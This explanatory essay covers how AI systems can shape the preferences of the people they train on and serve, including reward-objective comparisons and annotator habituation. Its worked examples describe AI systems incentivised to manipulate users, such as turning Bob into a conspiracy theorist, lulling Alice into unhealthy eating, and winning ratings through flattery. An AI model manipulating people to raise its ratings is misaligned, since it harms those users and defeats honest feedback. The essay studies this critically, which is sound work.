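Researchers often describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. Because the reward function never changes, the model can't represent people whose preferences change.

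Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
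- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person would give this step when in cognitive state θ

A person in one cognitive state can also rate what the system would do to them in a different state. For example, someone who despises conspiracy theories can say how much they would mind if a system showed them more of these theories after they had come to enjoy them.

A person's possible selves may therefore disagree about which policy is best. For a given θ, a policy is best if it gives the highest expected sum of R_θ over all the steps. If no single policy is best for every θ the person could reach, the situation is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which self's ratings count.

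The framework measures influence relative to inaction. Suppose the system did nothing at every step. The person might still change, and Carroll and colleagues call this the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than inaction would:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the developer adds up rewards. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. The definition includes unintended side effects and doesn't separate good influence from bad. Ana's model taught her to check sources and Chloe's got her used to headings, and both count as influence.

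### When influencing Bob pays

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob starts with no wish to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. He rates the two actions differently in each state:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
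| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The situation is normatively ambiguous, because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and influenced Bob wants it always to.

Suppose the developer adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Natural Bob rates the first exposure, and influenced Bob rates all the later ones.

| Steps | Do nothing every time | Show conspiracy theories every time |
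|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than inaction over three or more steps. Two tables in the paper's appendix give a lower threshold, but these sums agree with its main text. Over ten steps, influence scores 800 and inaction 100.

Bob can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. Even if he rated the first exposure at −1,000, influencing him would still produce a higher total rating from the thirteenth step on. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed person's average rating would be higher in the long run, changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon.

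Adding these scores assumes that natural Bob and influenced Bob use the same scale, so that 100 points from influenced Bob cancel out −100 from natural Bob. Preference data can't show whether they do, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If we subtracted 200 from both of influenced Bob's ratings, giving −300 for inaction and −100 for conspiracy theories, he would make exactly the same choices, but influencing him would never give the higher total, however long the horizon.

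Another example in the appendix shows how much this assumption can distort the result. A person originally rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Two steps of inaction total 5 + 5 = 10, while influence followed by inaction totals 0 + 25 = 25. Influencing the person therefore gives the higher real-time sum, even though they prefer inaction in both states.

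We also can't tell from the ratings whether a change would be good for someone. In the appendix, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, has the same four ratings as Bob. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates while tired and welcomes once she has energy. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, though Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic. A rule that uses only the ratings has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs another reason, such as the value of exercise or the fact that the theories are false.

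### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings should count.

| Objective | What it optimizes | Appeal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings of each step by the person as they are at that step | The person who lives through a moment gets to rate it | It can pay to change people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final reward | Ratings of every step by the person as they are at the end | People often understand things better in hindsight | It rewards manipulation that leaves people satisfied |
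| Initial reward | Ratings of every step by the person as they were at the start | It seems to remove any reason to change people | It can lock people in, or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the person they would have become without the system | It allows for ordinary growth | It ignores what people could learn from the system, and can still favour harmful influence |
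| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, but only under policies that leave the natural evolution of preferences unchanged | It rules out influence | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current person's rating of the next step alone | It gives no credit for raising later ratings | It allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
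| Privileged reward | Ratings by one chosen self, such as a fully informed one | It works well if the developer chooses well | The developer has to know which self is right |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction, and that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another | No self does worse than under inaction | It often allows only inaction |

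If Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps, an AI optimizing the real-time or final objective will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Optimizing privileged reward does so only if the developer chooses influenced Bob's preferences as the standard. The other five objectives don't have this effect, but each fails in other cases.

### Why the earliest preferences can trap people

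The initial objective uses the preferences people had before the system could change them, so it may seem the natural remedy for shaped preferences. Sometimes people want this. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first request resembles Ulysses asking his crew to tie him to the mast, and she might reasonably feel let down if the assistant gave in at once.

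Alice's first request is about how her later wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't express such meta-preferences directly, but *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses them to limit which policies a system may follow.

But people don't always start with preferences worth keeping. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his ratings, perhaps because of a friend. The best policy by those ratings is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later drifts back to his natural state, the system will show him conspiracy theories again, because it still uses the ratings he gave as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

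They describe a more realistic case with a therapy chatbot. The developer learns what Charlie wants at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and then trains the chatbot over long simulated conversations to satisfy those wants. We might expect the chatbot to encourage the unhealthy patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them. Good therapy often changes what a client wants from it, so a chatbot bound to satisfy the client's first wishes would sometimes have to prevent the therapy from working.

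The initial objective doesn't reliably preserve people's first preferences either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant should push him into a poet's life according to his initial ratings. Once he lives it, he hates it and rates it at −10 a step, but the assistant keeps pushing him because it still uses his old ratings, in which poetry scores higher.

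### Why retraining does not cure lock-in

The developer could collect new ratings every month and update the reward model when Bob changes his mind. This helps when something outside the system changes his mind and the developer asks him again before the system changes it back.

But a conspiracy theorist who sees conspiracy theories every day will probably still be one at the next survey, and will ask for more. Suppose the system relearned Bob's ratings at every step and always planned by the latest ones. It would leave Bob alone if he started out natural and keep influencing him if he started out influenced. He would stay in whichever state the developer first found him, and every later survey would seem to justify the policy.

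Bob's answers are up to date, but they can't show how he would answer if the system had treated him differently, so surveying him more often doesn't help. Retraining can correct a developer's misunderstanding of what Bob wants now, but it can't correct the developer's influence on him if the developer already understands him perfectly and is helping to keep his preferences the same.

Retraining can also give a system an incentive to influence users, even if it had none at first. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that picks only the next video but predicts how long the user will watch during the whole session. Each version learns from sessions that the previous version produced, so its predictions come to reflect what the recommender does later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as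 planning the whole session in advance. They caution that real platforms change constantly and filter recommendations in other ways. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot retrained on whether users came back the following month.

### Why the last word can excuse manipulation

A good argument for trusting later preferences is that people often don't know what they like until they have tried it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a person who doesn't know their own reward function and acts imperfectly while learning their preferences from the rewards they receive. An observer tries to infer those preferences from the person's behaviour alone. In this model, the person's choices change because they are learning about a reward function that stays the same, so their later choices are usually better evidence of it.

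This fits Ana, who found out what sources were good for, but not Bob, whose reward function changed. An observer who saw only their changed choices couldn't tell learning from a change in reward function, so the argument for later preferences works only when we have another reason to think the person learned something.

The final objective scores every step by the later Bob's preferences, including the exposure that turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Influence scores 100 and inaction 10 over one step, and 300 and 30 over three. Natural Bob's rating of −100 is never counted. The real-time objective would at least have protected him if the horizon were short enough.

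Manipulation can be much less dramatic than promoting a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues imagine that soothing Alice's worries about her health led to higher satisfaction during training than encouraging her to eat well. An assistant trained this way might help her become someone who eats badly without guilt, which would horrify the Alice who asked for help. She would then sincerely approve of what the assistant had done, even on reflection, but it would have helped to produce that approval.

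In a later paper, Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person when judged from one point in time and bad when judged from another, which offers a way to take both Alices seriously. Some experiences change people so deeply that what they have adapted to really becomes better for them than the alternative would now be. But their earlier selves may still have a complaint if a different change would have made them better off.

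A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a lonely man has grown used to a chatbot's company. His life now goes at 6 out of 10, and would go at 3 if he had to spend his evenings with people instead. If he had joined a club two years ago, he would have come to enjoy people's company and his life would now be at 8. The chatbot is better for him today, but his earlier self still lost the chance to reach 8. These numbers measure how well his life goes, so to use them we must assume that we can compare the well-being of different possible selves, which we couldn't do from his ratings alone.

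Terlazzo does not write about AI training, but the argument is relevant because a chatbot has long-standing and new users at the same time. The lonely man's current preference is a good reason to keep the chatbot available to him, but a poor reason to steer a newcomer the same way, since the newcomer could still join the club. Training one model on long-standing users' ratings and offering it to everyone treats both cases the same.

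### Why a veto for every self may leave only inaction

Carroll and colleagues' own rule, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), avoids choosing between a person's selves. It requires every self the person could become to rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. The rule generalizes Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, under which people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

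The rule works when the selves all object to the same outcome. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is better, but all three think staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

Bob's natural and influenced selves agree on much less. Natural Bob rates three steps of inaction at 30, and two steps of inaction plus one exposure at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes even a single exposure. Influenced Bob rates three steps of inaction at −300, but he can't veto them, because the rule only compares other policies with inaction and inaction always passes. Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, so the rule chooses inaction for her too, and she stays on the couch.

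The rule would become stricter as a system became more capable, because each new way of changing people adds a possible self who can veto the system's actions. If a chatbot could persuade a user that vaccines are a plot, the persuaded version of that user could veto accurate answers about vaccines, even if the chatbot never did the persuading. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may allow only inaction in many domains. They think this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

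"Inaction" is also unclear when someone asks whether rice is safe to eat. If it means refusing to answer, Chloe today and Chloe two years ago would probably both prefer either Answer A or Answer B to a refusal. Both answers would then pass, and the rule doesn't settle which to give, because she ranks them differently now than she did then. If inaction means answering in the previous model's style, the rule keeps that style, whatever it was.

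### Annotators before and after chatbots

Annotators complicate this, because the person who rates an answer is usually not the person it is for. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the final objective if each small piece of text counts as a step. Annotators read a whole answer before judging it, so it can get a good rating partly by changing their minds while they read, for instance through flattery or an air of authority.

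This comparison assumes that annotators return to the same starting state before they read each answer. Habituation would break that assumption, because what annotators read last month or last year would affect how they judge the next answer. Carroll and colleagues expect that, without such assumptions, training would follow an unstructured mix of preferences from different people and cognitive states, which might not match the preferences of any possible person.

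The proportions of that mixture affect the scores. Suppose 80% of annotators with long experience of chatbots prefer headings, compared with 40% of those with little. If the two groups are equal in size, 60% of labels favour headings and the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.4. If 90% of annotators have long experience, 76% of labels favour headings and the gap is about 1.15. The gap has nearly tripled even though neither group's preferences have changed. Unless the developer records how much annotators have used chatbots, it can't distinguish this shift from a growing taste for headings.

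Developers could try to recover earlier preferences from old data. OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT before it released ChatGPT, from annotators who can't have had much experience with chatbots. But OpenAI chose them partly because their judgments agreed with those of its researchers, and they compared answers written by the models of the time. Their labels can't show whether they would have wanted working links to sources if neither answer had any, or how they would have judged an agent that spends hours editing a program.

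Old labels are also out of date because people's tastes would have changed since 2022 even if nobody had released a chatbot. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, old labels are evidence about the initial self, not about the person who would exist today without the system. A developer who trained on them to avoid the influence of chatbots would also discard several years of ordinary change in people's preferences.

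To learn what people would prefer today without chatbots' influence, a developer might look for annotators who have never used one. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many such people remain, and they may be unusual. If 40% of non-users and 70% of users liked headings, chatbots might have created the difference, or people who disliked headings might have avoided chatbots. Non-users also read text that chatbots have influenced.

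Measuring the baseline can also change it, because people who have never seen a chatbot's answers must read them to judge them. Each person can give only a few judgements before they no longer count as unexposed. In the study by Shi and colleagues, five minutes of conversation with an AI changed whom some people wanted to talk to next. A company could keep recruiting newcomers, but as more people use chatbots, the remaining newcomers will be fewer and probably less like everyone else.

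### Without this model, or without any AI?

A baseline preference, as defined earlier, leaves out only the influence of the model in question. A developer could instead ask what people would prefer if no AI existed. Researchers face a similar choice when they measure how much a social media algorithm promotes certain posts. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers have compared the algorithm with showing the newest posts first, with other recommenders, with random recommendations and with having no platform at all. In their own clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

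The preferences people would have without this model are easier to study, because a company can keep a random group of users on an older version and compare their preferences with everyone else's. The comparison also concerns something the company controls, and it helps show whether the company's product has raised its own ratings.

But it can hide an influence that several companies share. Suppose 30% of people would like headings if there were no chatbots, and 75% like them now that five companies offer chatbots that use them. If any one company withdrew its chatbot, its users would switch to a rival's, and the figure might fall only to 73%. Each company would therefore estimate its own influence at two percentage points. The five estimates add up to ten points, but the chatbots together raised the figure by 45.

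Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a gradual change in the same way. In the worked model of the feedback loop, no single step exceeds five percentage points when influence is strong, but the steps add up to 50. A company would have to keep comparing new models with the same earlier model to see the whole change.

The "without any AI" comparison would capture the combined effect, but it requires guessing what people would have read instead. They might have spent more time on websites already full of headings and bullet points. The comparison would also discard lessons like Ana's. And no developer can remove chatbots from its users' world, so the comparison gives little help in choosing between two ways of writing an answer.

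For a question about style, it would be more useful to compare people who have had the same help from AI in different styles. The month-long trial proposed earlier would do this for headings and plain paragraphs. Neither group would be unexposed, and a month can't undo any effect earlier chatbots had on their tastes. But if each group came to prefer the style it was given, the developer would know that it could have produced either preference, and that neither was a good reason for having chosen that style.

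## Deciding which shaped preferences to train on

A developer that could have taught people to like either headings or plain paragraphs still has to choose a style for its next model. It can follow the preferences people have now, discount or replace the ones it distrusts, limit how much its models change people, or train the model to meet agreed standards instead of preferences.

### Four policies and their costs

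The main argument for training on current preferences, rather than those of 2022, is that they belong to the people the next model will serve. Developers can also be wrong about what people want, and asking users is a way to find out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the assumption that an assistant serves people better if it draws on what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with their personal details and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without personal details in 41.9%. When the model was encouraged to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic judges chose the personalised answers much more often than the users did. The researchers had selected pairs in which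 memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use. But a developer that assumed personalisation helps, or relied on automatic judges, would have personalised too much.

The drawback of this policy is that a company gets credit for tastes it created. It also passes those tastes on to newcomers, who don't yet share them.

A developer could instead give suspect labels less weight by multiplying each label's training penalty by a number between 0 and 1. This is technically easy, but the developer needs a reason for choosing the number. Collecting the labels again is another option, but it is expensive. The Duolingo team that built *WhoSaidIt* found it impractical to relabel all of the about 195,000 short texts it started with, so it concentrated on those where a model disagreed with the original label. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it works poorly for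 finding labels that earlier models have shaped, because a model is likely to agree with those.

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a limit on influence in *Constructive Alignment*. Write θ(t) for a person's preferences at time t, π for the way the system behaves, and π₀ for some other way of behaving that serves as a comparison. The preference divergence is the distance, d, between the preferences we would expect under each:

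Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t) under π], E[θ(t) under π₀])

A system may behave in a given way only if Δ(t) never exceeds a cap and its sum over all steps stays within a budget B.

Suppose Chloe would want headings in 30% of answers if she used a comparison chatbot, but in 34%, 38% and 42% after one, two and three months with the new one. The divergence is 4, 8 and 12 points, for a total of 24. If the budget for the total is 30 points and the cap for any one month is 10, the new chatbot stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in the third month.

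Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but their definition limits how far preferences are from the comparison. Chloe's slow climb to 12 points breaks the cap just as a sudden jump would. To limit speed, they would have to cap the change in Δ from one month to the next, which is 4 points here. Oddly, a lasting change also keeps using up the budget every month. If a model made Ana want citations in 5% more answers and then had no further effect, she would still use up 60 points in a year.

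Applying these limits also requires choosing a baseline against which to measure the shift. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Ana's habit of checking sources is a large shift compared with having no help, but hardly a shift compared with having a good tutor, who would have taught her the same habit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences encode harm, as with addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to measure preferences and how large the budget should be, so a developer would have to make these decisions before applying the rule.

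Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the target for an AI system should be standards appropriate to its social role, rather than preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets people's values change without manipulating them, and respects the interests of others. Preferences would still be useful as evidence. They point out that annotators already tend to judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, rather than what they would like for themselves.

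This policy can protect things that the majority's taste would not. In an example from Tan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, regardless of how many users would enjoy the stories or what shaped their enjoyment.

But such standards are often too general to settle questions of style. A good assistant could give either Answer A or Answer B about the rice. Tan and colleagues also accept that people's values may drift in legitimate ways, which might include Chloe's growing taste for headings. They concede that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

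The negotiators will have used models too. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. If negotiators have grown used to chatbots that offer sympathy before advice, they may come to think a good assistant has to do this.

Negotiation can still reduce the problem if people have to defend their proposals. Tan and colleagues favour the more demanding view of fairness, on which a standard needs a justification that no stakeholder could reasonably reject. A rule that citations must support their claims would pass this test even if everyone who proposed it had learned it from a chatbot, but a rule that answers must have headings would fail if the only reason given were that people are used to them. When people can't agree and the choice affects nobody else, Tan and colleagues see little harm in each party running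 a system that suits its own goals. That seems right for headings, and it would let the negotiators concentrate on matters such as accuracy and manipulation.

### What different checks can detect

To discount labels sensibly, a developer has to find out what shaped them. Ben's case is the easiest to check. The developer can record what annotators think before showing them any model output, as *WhoSaidIt* did, then show them the suggestion and ask again. The developer can estimate the suggestion's influence from the number of annotators who switch.

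This check can't detect a taste that an annotator had before starting work, and it can miss influence that enters through the instructions. The Duolingo team used GPT-4o to find patterns in earlier labels, and its language experts drew on the results when they wrote the annotators' guidelines. Hiring experts and showing them suggestions isn't a proven substitute for having annotators judge before they see any. Schroeder and colleagues think crowdworkers may be especially easy to sway, but they did not test whether experts are harder to sway.

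Asking the same question again later can reveal labels that depended on a passing mood or a cue on the screen. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". For their reward model, the researchers then kept only the 291 pairs with strong preferences.

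The retest only weakly supports that decision. The difference is about 15 percentage points, but there were so few comparisons that the 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to 37, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the comparisons coming from only ten people. People may also have many slight preferences about style, so a developer that discarded slight preferences could lose much of what users think about headings.

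A retest is more informative if the developer also swaps the positions of the answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with annotators who rated how similar pairs of answers were. After a substantial delay, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. These figures don't show how stable preferences are, because the annotators rated similarity rather than saying which answer they liked. Chloe would probably pass every retest anyway, because habits are stable.

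For Dev, the developer needs to include answers written by people. Average results may hide how much annotators differ. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, some raters clearly favoured the original human passages for trustworthiness and authenticity, while others strongly favoured a model's rewrites. The human answers must also match the model's in accuracy and effort, or annotators may simply be choosing the better answer.

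Human writing that models haven't influenced is getting harder to find. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which has recently become a marker of model-era writing in language technology research. Papers signed by humans have started using it too. Readers treated the phrase as a sign of machine writing, yet they couldn't tell machine-written text from human text. A developer that commissioned human answers today might therefore still get the chatbot style. Texts from before 2022 would avoid this problem but wouldn't cover recent subjects.

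Ratings after weeks of use can show whether an initial liking lasts, as when the warm chatbots' lead shrank over a month. But ratings can also rise regardless of what the developer changes. In *Tailored to you*, people came to feel closer to the chatbot in every condition, so the developer needs a comparison group. It also needs to ask specific questions, because satisfaction ratings alone can miss a problem. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users noticed their essays sounded less like them, yet these users were about as satisfied as other people.

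Annotators' preferences may also depend on the conditions they work in. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under prolonged strain, perhaps from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional sympathy. Datasets seldom record how an annotator was feeling, so the paper proposes looking at indirect signs, such as the share of distressing prompts someone has recently read, the length of a session, and the gaps between judgements.

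The hypothesis gains support if labels drift along with these signs, even after the developer allows for changes in topic, model and instructions, and loses support if labels stay stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this audit but report no results from it, and they accept that it couldn't prove that strain caused the drift. They also point out that the usual test of a reward model, how well it predicts labels it wasn't trained on, can't detect a bias shared by the annotators who produced the training and test labels. The test would miss habituation for the same reason.

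### Heavy users, light users and the reason they differ

Comparing annotators by how much they have used chatbots is cheap, because the developer only has to ask them. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 heavy users prefer a chatbot's style to a plainer one, compared with 480 of 1,000 light users. The difference is 62% − 48%, or 14 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is

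√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval is 14 ± 1.96 × 2.2, which runs from about 10 to 18 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation assumes that all 2,000 people judge independently. Annotators often work in groups that share an employer, training and instructions, and people in the same group may judge alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction, which divides the number of people by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar its members' answers are. With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The interval then runs from about −6 to 34 points, which includes zero. Nobody has measured ρ for preference annotators, so 0.1 is only an illustration. Even so, a developer should at least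 record which group each annotator belongs to.

Even if the difference is real, using chatbots may not have caused it. Suppose 90% of people who like to skim prefer the chatbot's style, compared with 20% of people who like to read every word, and that neither figure changes with use. If skimmers are drawn to chatbots, they might make up 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users. The shares who prefer the style are then

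heavy users: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

light users: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%

If people who like to skim are more likely to use chatbots, that could explain the whole difference in preferences between users and non-users, even if chatbots have changed nobody's preference. In that case, a developer that knew who liked to skim could compare skimmers who use chatbots with skimmers who don't, and it would find no gap. But it can't measure every trait that might lead someone to use chatbots.

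Shi and colleagues' study of emotional support shows how misleading self-selection can be. If everyone had received the partner they chose, the AI would have seemed better in general. Random assignment showed that it was better only for people who had chosen it.

A randomized trial like the one proposed earlier for habituation would make skimmers about equally common in both groups. Suppose the trial gave half of 2,000 light users the chatbot's style and the other half plainer answers, and after three months 55% of the first group and 49% of the second preferred the chatbot's style. The difference would be 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10. The developer should count everyone in the group they started in, even if they quit, because people who dislike the style may be the most likely to leave.

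Such a result would be good evidence that three months with the style makes some light users prefer it. It wouldn't show that exposure caused 6 of the original 14 points, because the heavy users may have had years of exposure and may respond differently.

Showing that an AI shaped a preference would still leave open whether to discount it. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of people assigned to talk to an AI chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the conversation shaped their choice, at least immediately afterwards. But the conversation also raised people's opinion of the AI's support. Afterwards, people who had originally wanted a human rated that support about as highly as people who had wanted an AI rated it before their conversations. If their earlier expectations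 were too low, a developer that restored their old preference would be restoring one based on a mistake.

A trial could find the same 6-point effect whether people learned to find advice faster with the style, just got used to it, or found weak answers more authoritative because of it. The tests of reading speed and of spotting bad advice described earlier could help distinguish these explanations, but the developer would still have to decide what it wanted the labels for.

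### What to do with the four labels

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all chose Answer A. The table gives each label a purpose that a developer might plausibly have had.

| Annotator | Why the developer wanted the label | How the preference or label was shaped | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | To learn whether citations make an answer easier to check | A model led her to the original sources, and she learned how often summaries got them wrong | Keep it, and check separately that the citations support the advice |
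| Ben | To get his own view of which answer is better | "Suggested choice: A" appeared before he read either answer | Set it aside and ask again later without the suggestion |
| Chloe | To learn what regular users like to read | Two years of daily use made her fond of the style | Keep it for that purpose, but don't treat it as evidence that headings help people or that this company's model is better than a rival's |
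| Dev | To learn how much people would like plainer or more personal answers | He may have adapted to having only model-written answers | Don't count it against plainer answers, and ask again after he has used good human-written ones for a few weeks |

Whether to train on a label can depend on the developer's purpose. Ben's label may be acceptable if his job is to apply the designers' taste, and Dev's may be a good guide to what he will enjoy tomorrow. If the developer wanted to know whether headings help people who have never used a chatbot, it would learn very little from Chloe's label.

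None of this is possible if the dataset records only that A beat B. The developer would have to store whether a suggestion appeared, roughly how much each annotator uses chatbots, and what question the annotator answered. It should also ask about each quality of an answer separately. If Ana says which answer has better support and Chloe says which is more pleasant to read, the developer can use Ana's judgement to reward good sourcing without also rewarding headings. Dev's history is harder to record, because he may not know whether he ever wanted anything else. For him, the developer may have to rely on the few weeks with human answers, which most companies could afford only for a sample.

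### Paternalism and the voice of heavy users

The table lets Chloe keep her headings and limits only what the developer may conclude from her label about other people and about its own performance. This is a reply to anyone who objects that a company has no business deciding which of Chloe's preferences are good enough, since adults pick up tastes from friends, advertisements and habit all the time and shops still sell them what they like.

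The objection is stronger when a developer refuses to give people what they want, as when OpenAI curbed GPT-4o's flattery. The developer then needs a reason based on the answers themselves, such as that flattery encourages people to make reckless decisions. It isn't enough that the developer's AI shaped the preference, since it may also have shaped Ana's liking for citations. Tan and colleagues say that a good assistant should respect people's autonomy in hard choices and not pretend to know which option is best. A developer can also respect users' autonomy in smaller matters by letting them choose between headings and plain paragraphs.

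The developer must still pick a default style for people who never open the settings. If one style helps readers find the advice or notice mistakes, that is a good reason to choose it. Otherwise, the developer might as well follow the taste of the people who will use the product, as long as it doesn't later cite their satisfaction as proof that it chose well.

Another objection is that discounting shaped preferences would deny a say to the people who use chatbots most. In the example of 2,000 annotators, 1,100 (55%) prefer the chatbot's style. If the developer drops the heavy users, only 48% of the remaining annotators prefer it, and the plainer style wins. The developer's choice of whom to exclude would therefore decide the result, even though heavy users might favor the chatbot's style only because people who already liked it chose to use chatbots more.

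Heavy users may also be better judges. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, frequent users were far better at recognising AI-written articles than people who didn't use the models for writing. The non-users often took any fancy word as a sign of AI, yet their average confidence was about 4 out of 5. The sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited four of the five frequent users because they resembled someone who had already done very well, so the study can't show that exposure made the difference. But a developer that excluded heavy users would also lose these skilled readers.

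On some questions, heavy users' preferences might deserve extra weight. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could choose annotators from the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may know better than a newcomer what it is like to depend on one.

If the question is what the product's users like, each group should count in proportion to its size. If 80% of users are heavy users, for example, the share who prefer the style is 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 48%, or about 59%. The light users' 48% is a better guide to what newcomers will like, though even light users aren't newcomers. Heavy users' labels would still count on questions about what heavy users want. If the question is whether answers in this style contain good advice, a developer should have to show that heavy users are worse at spotting bad advice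 before giving them less say.
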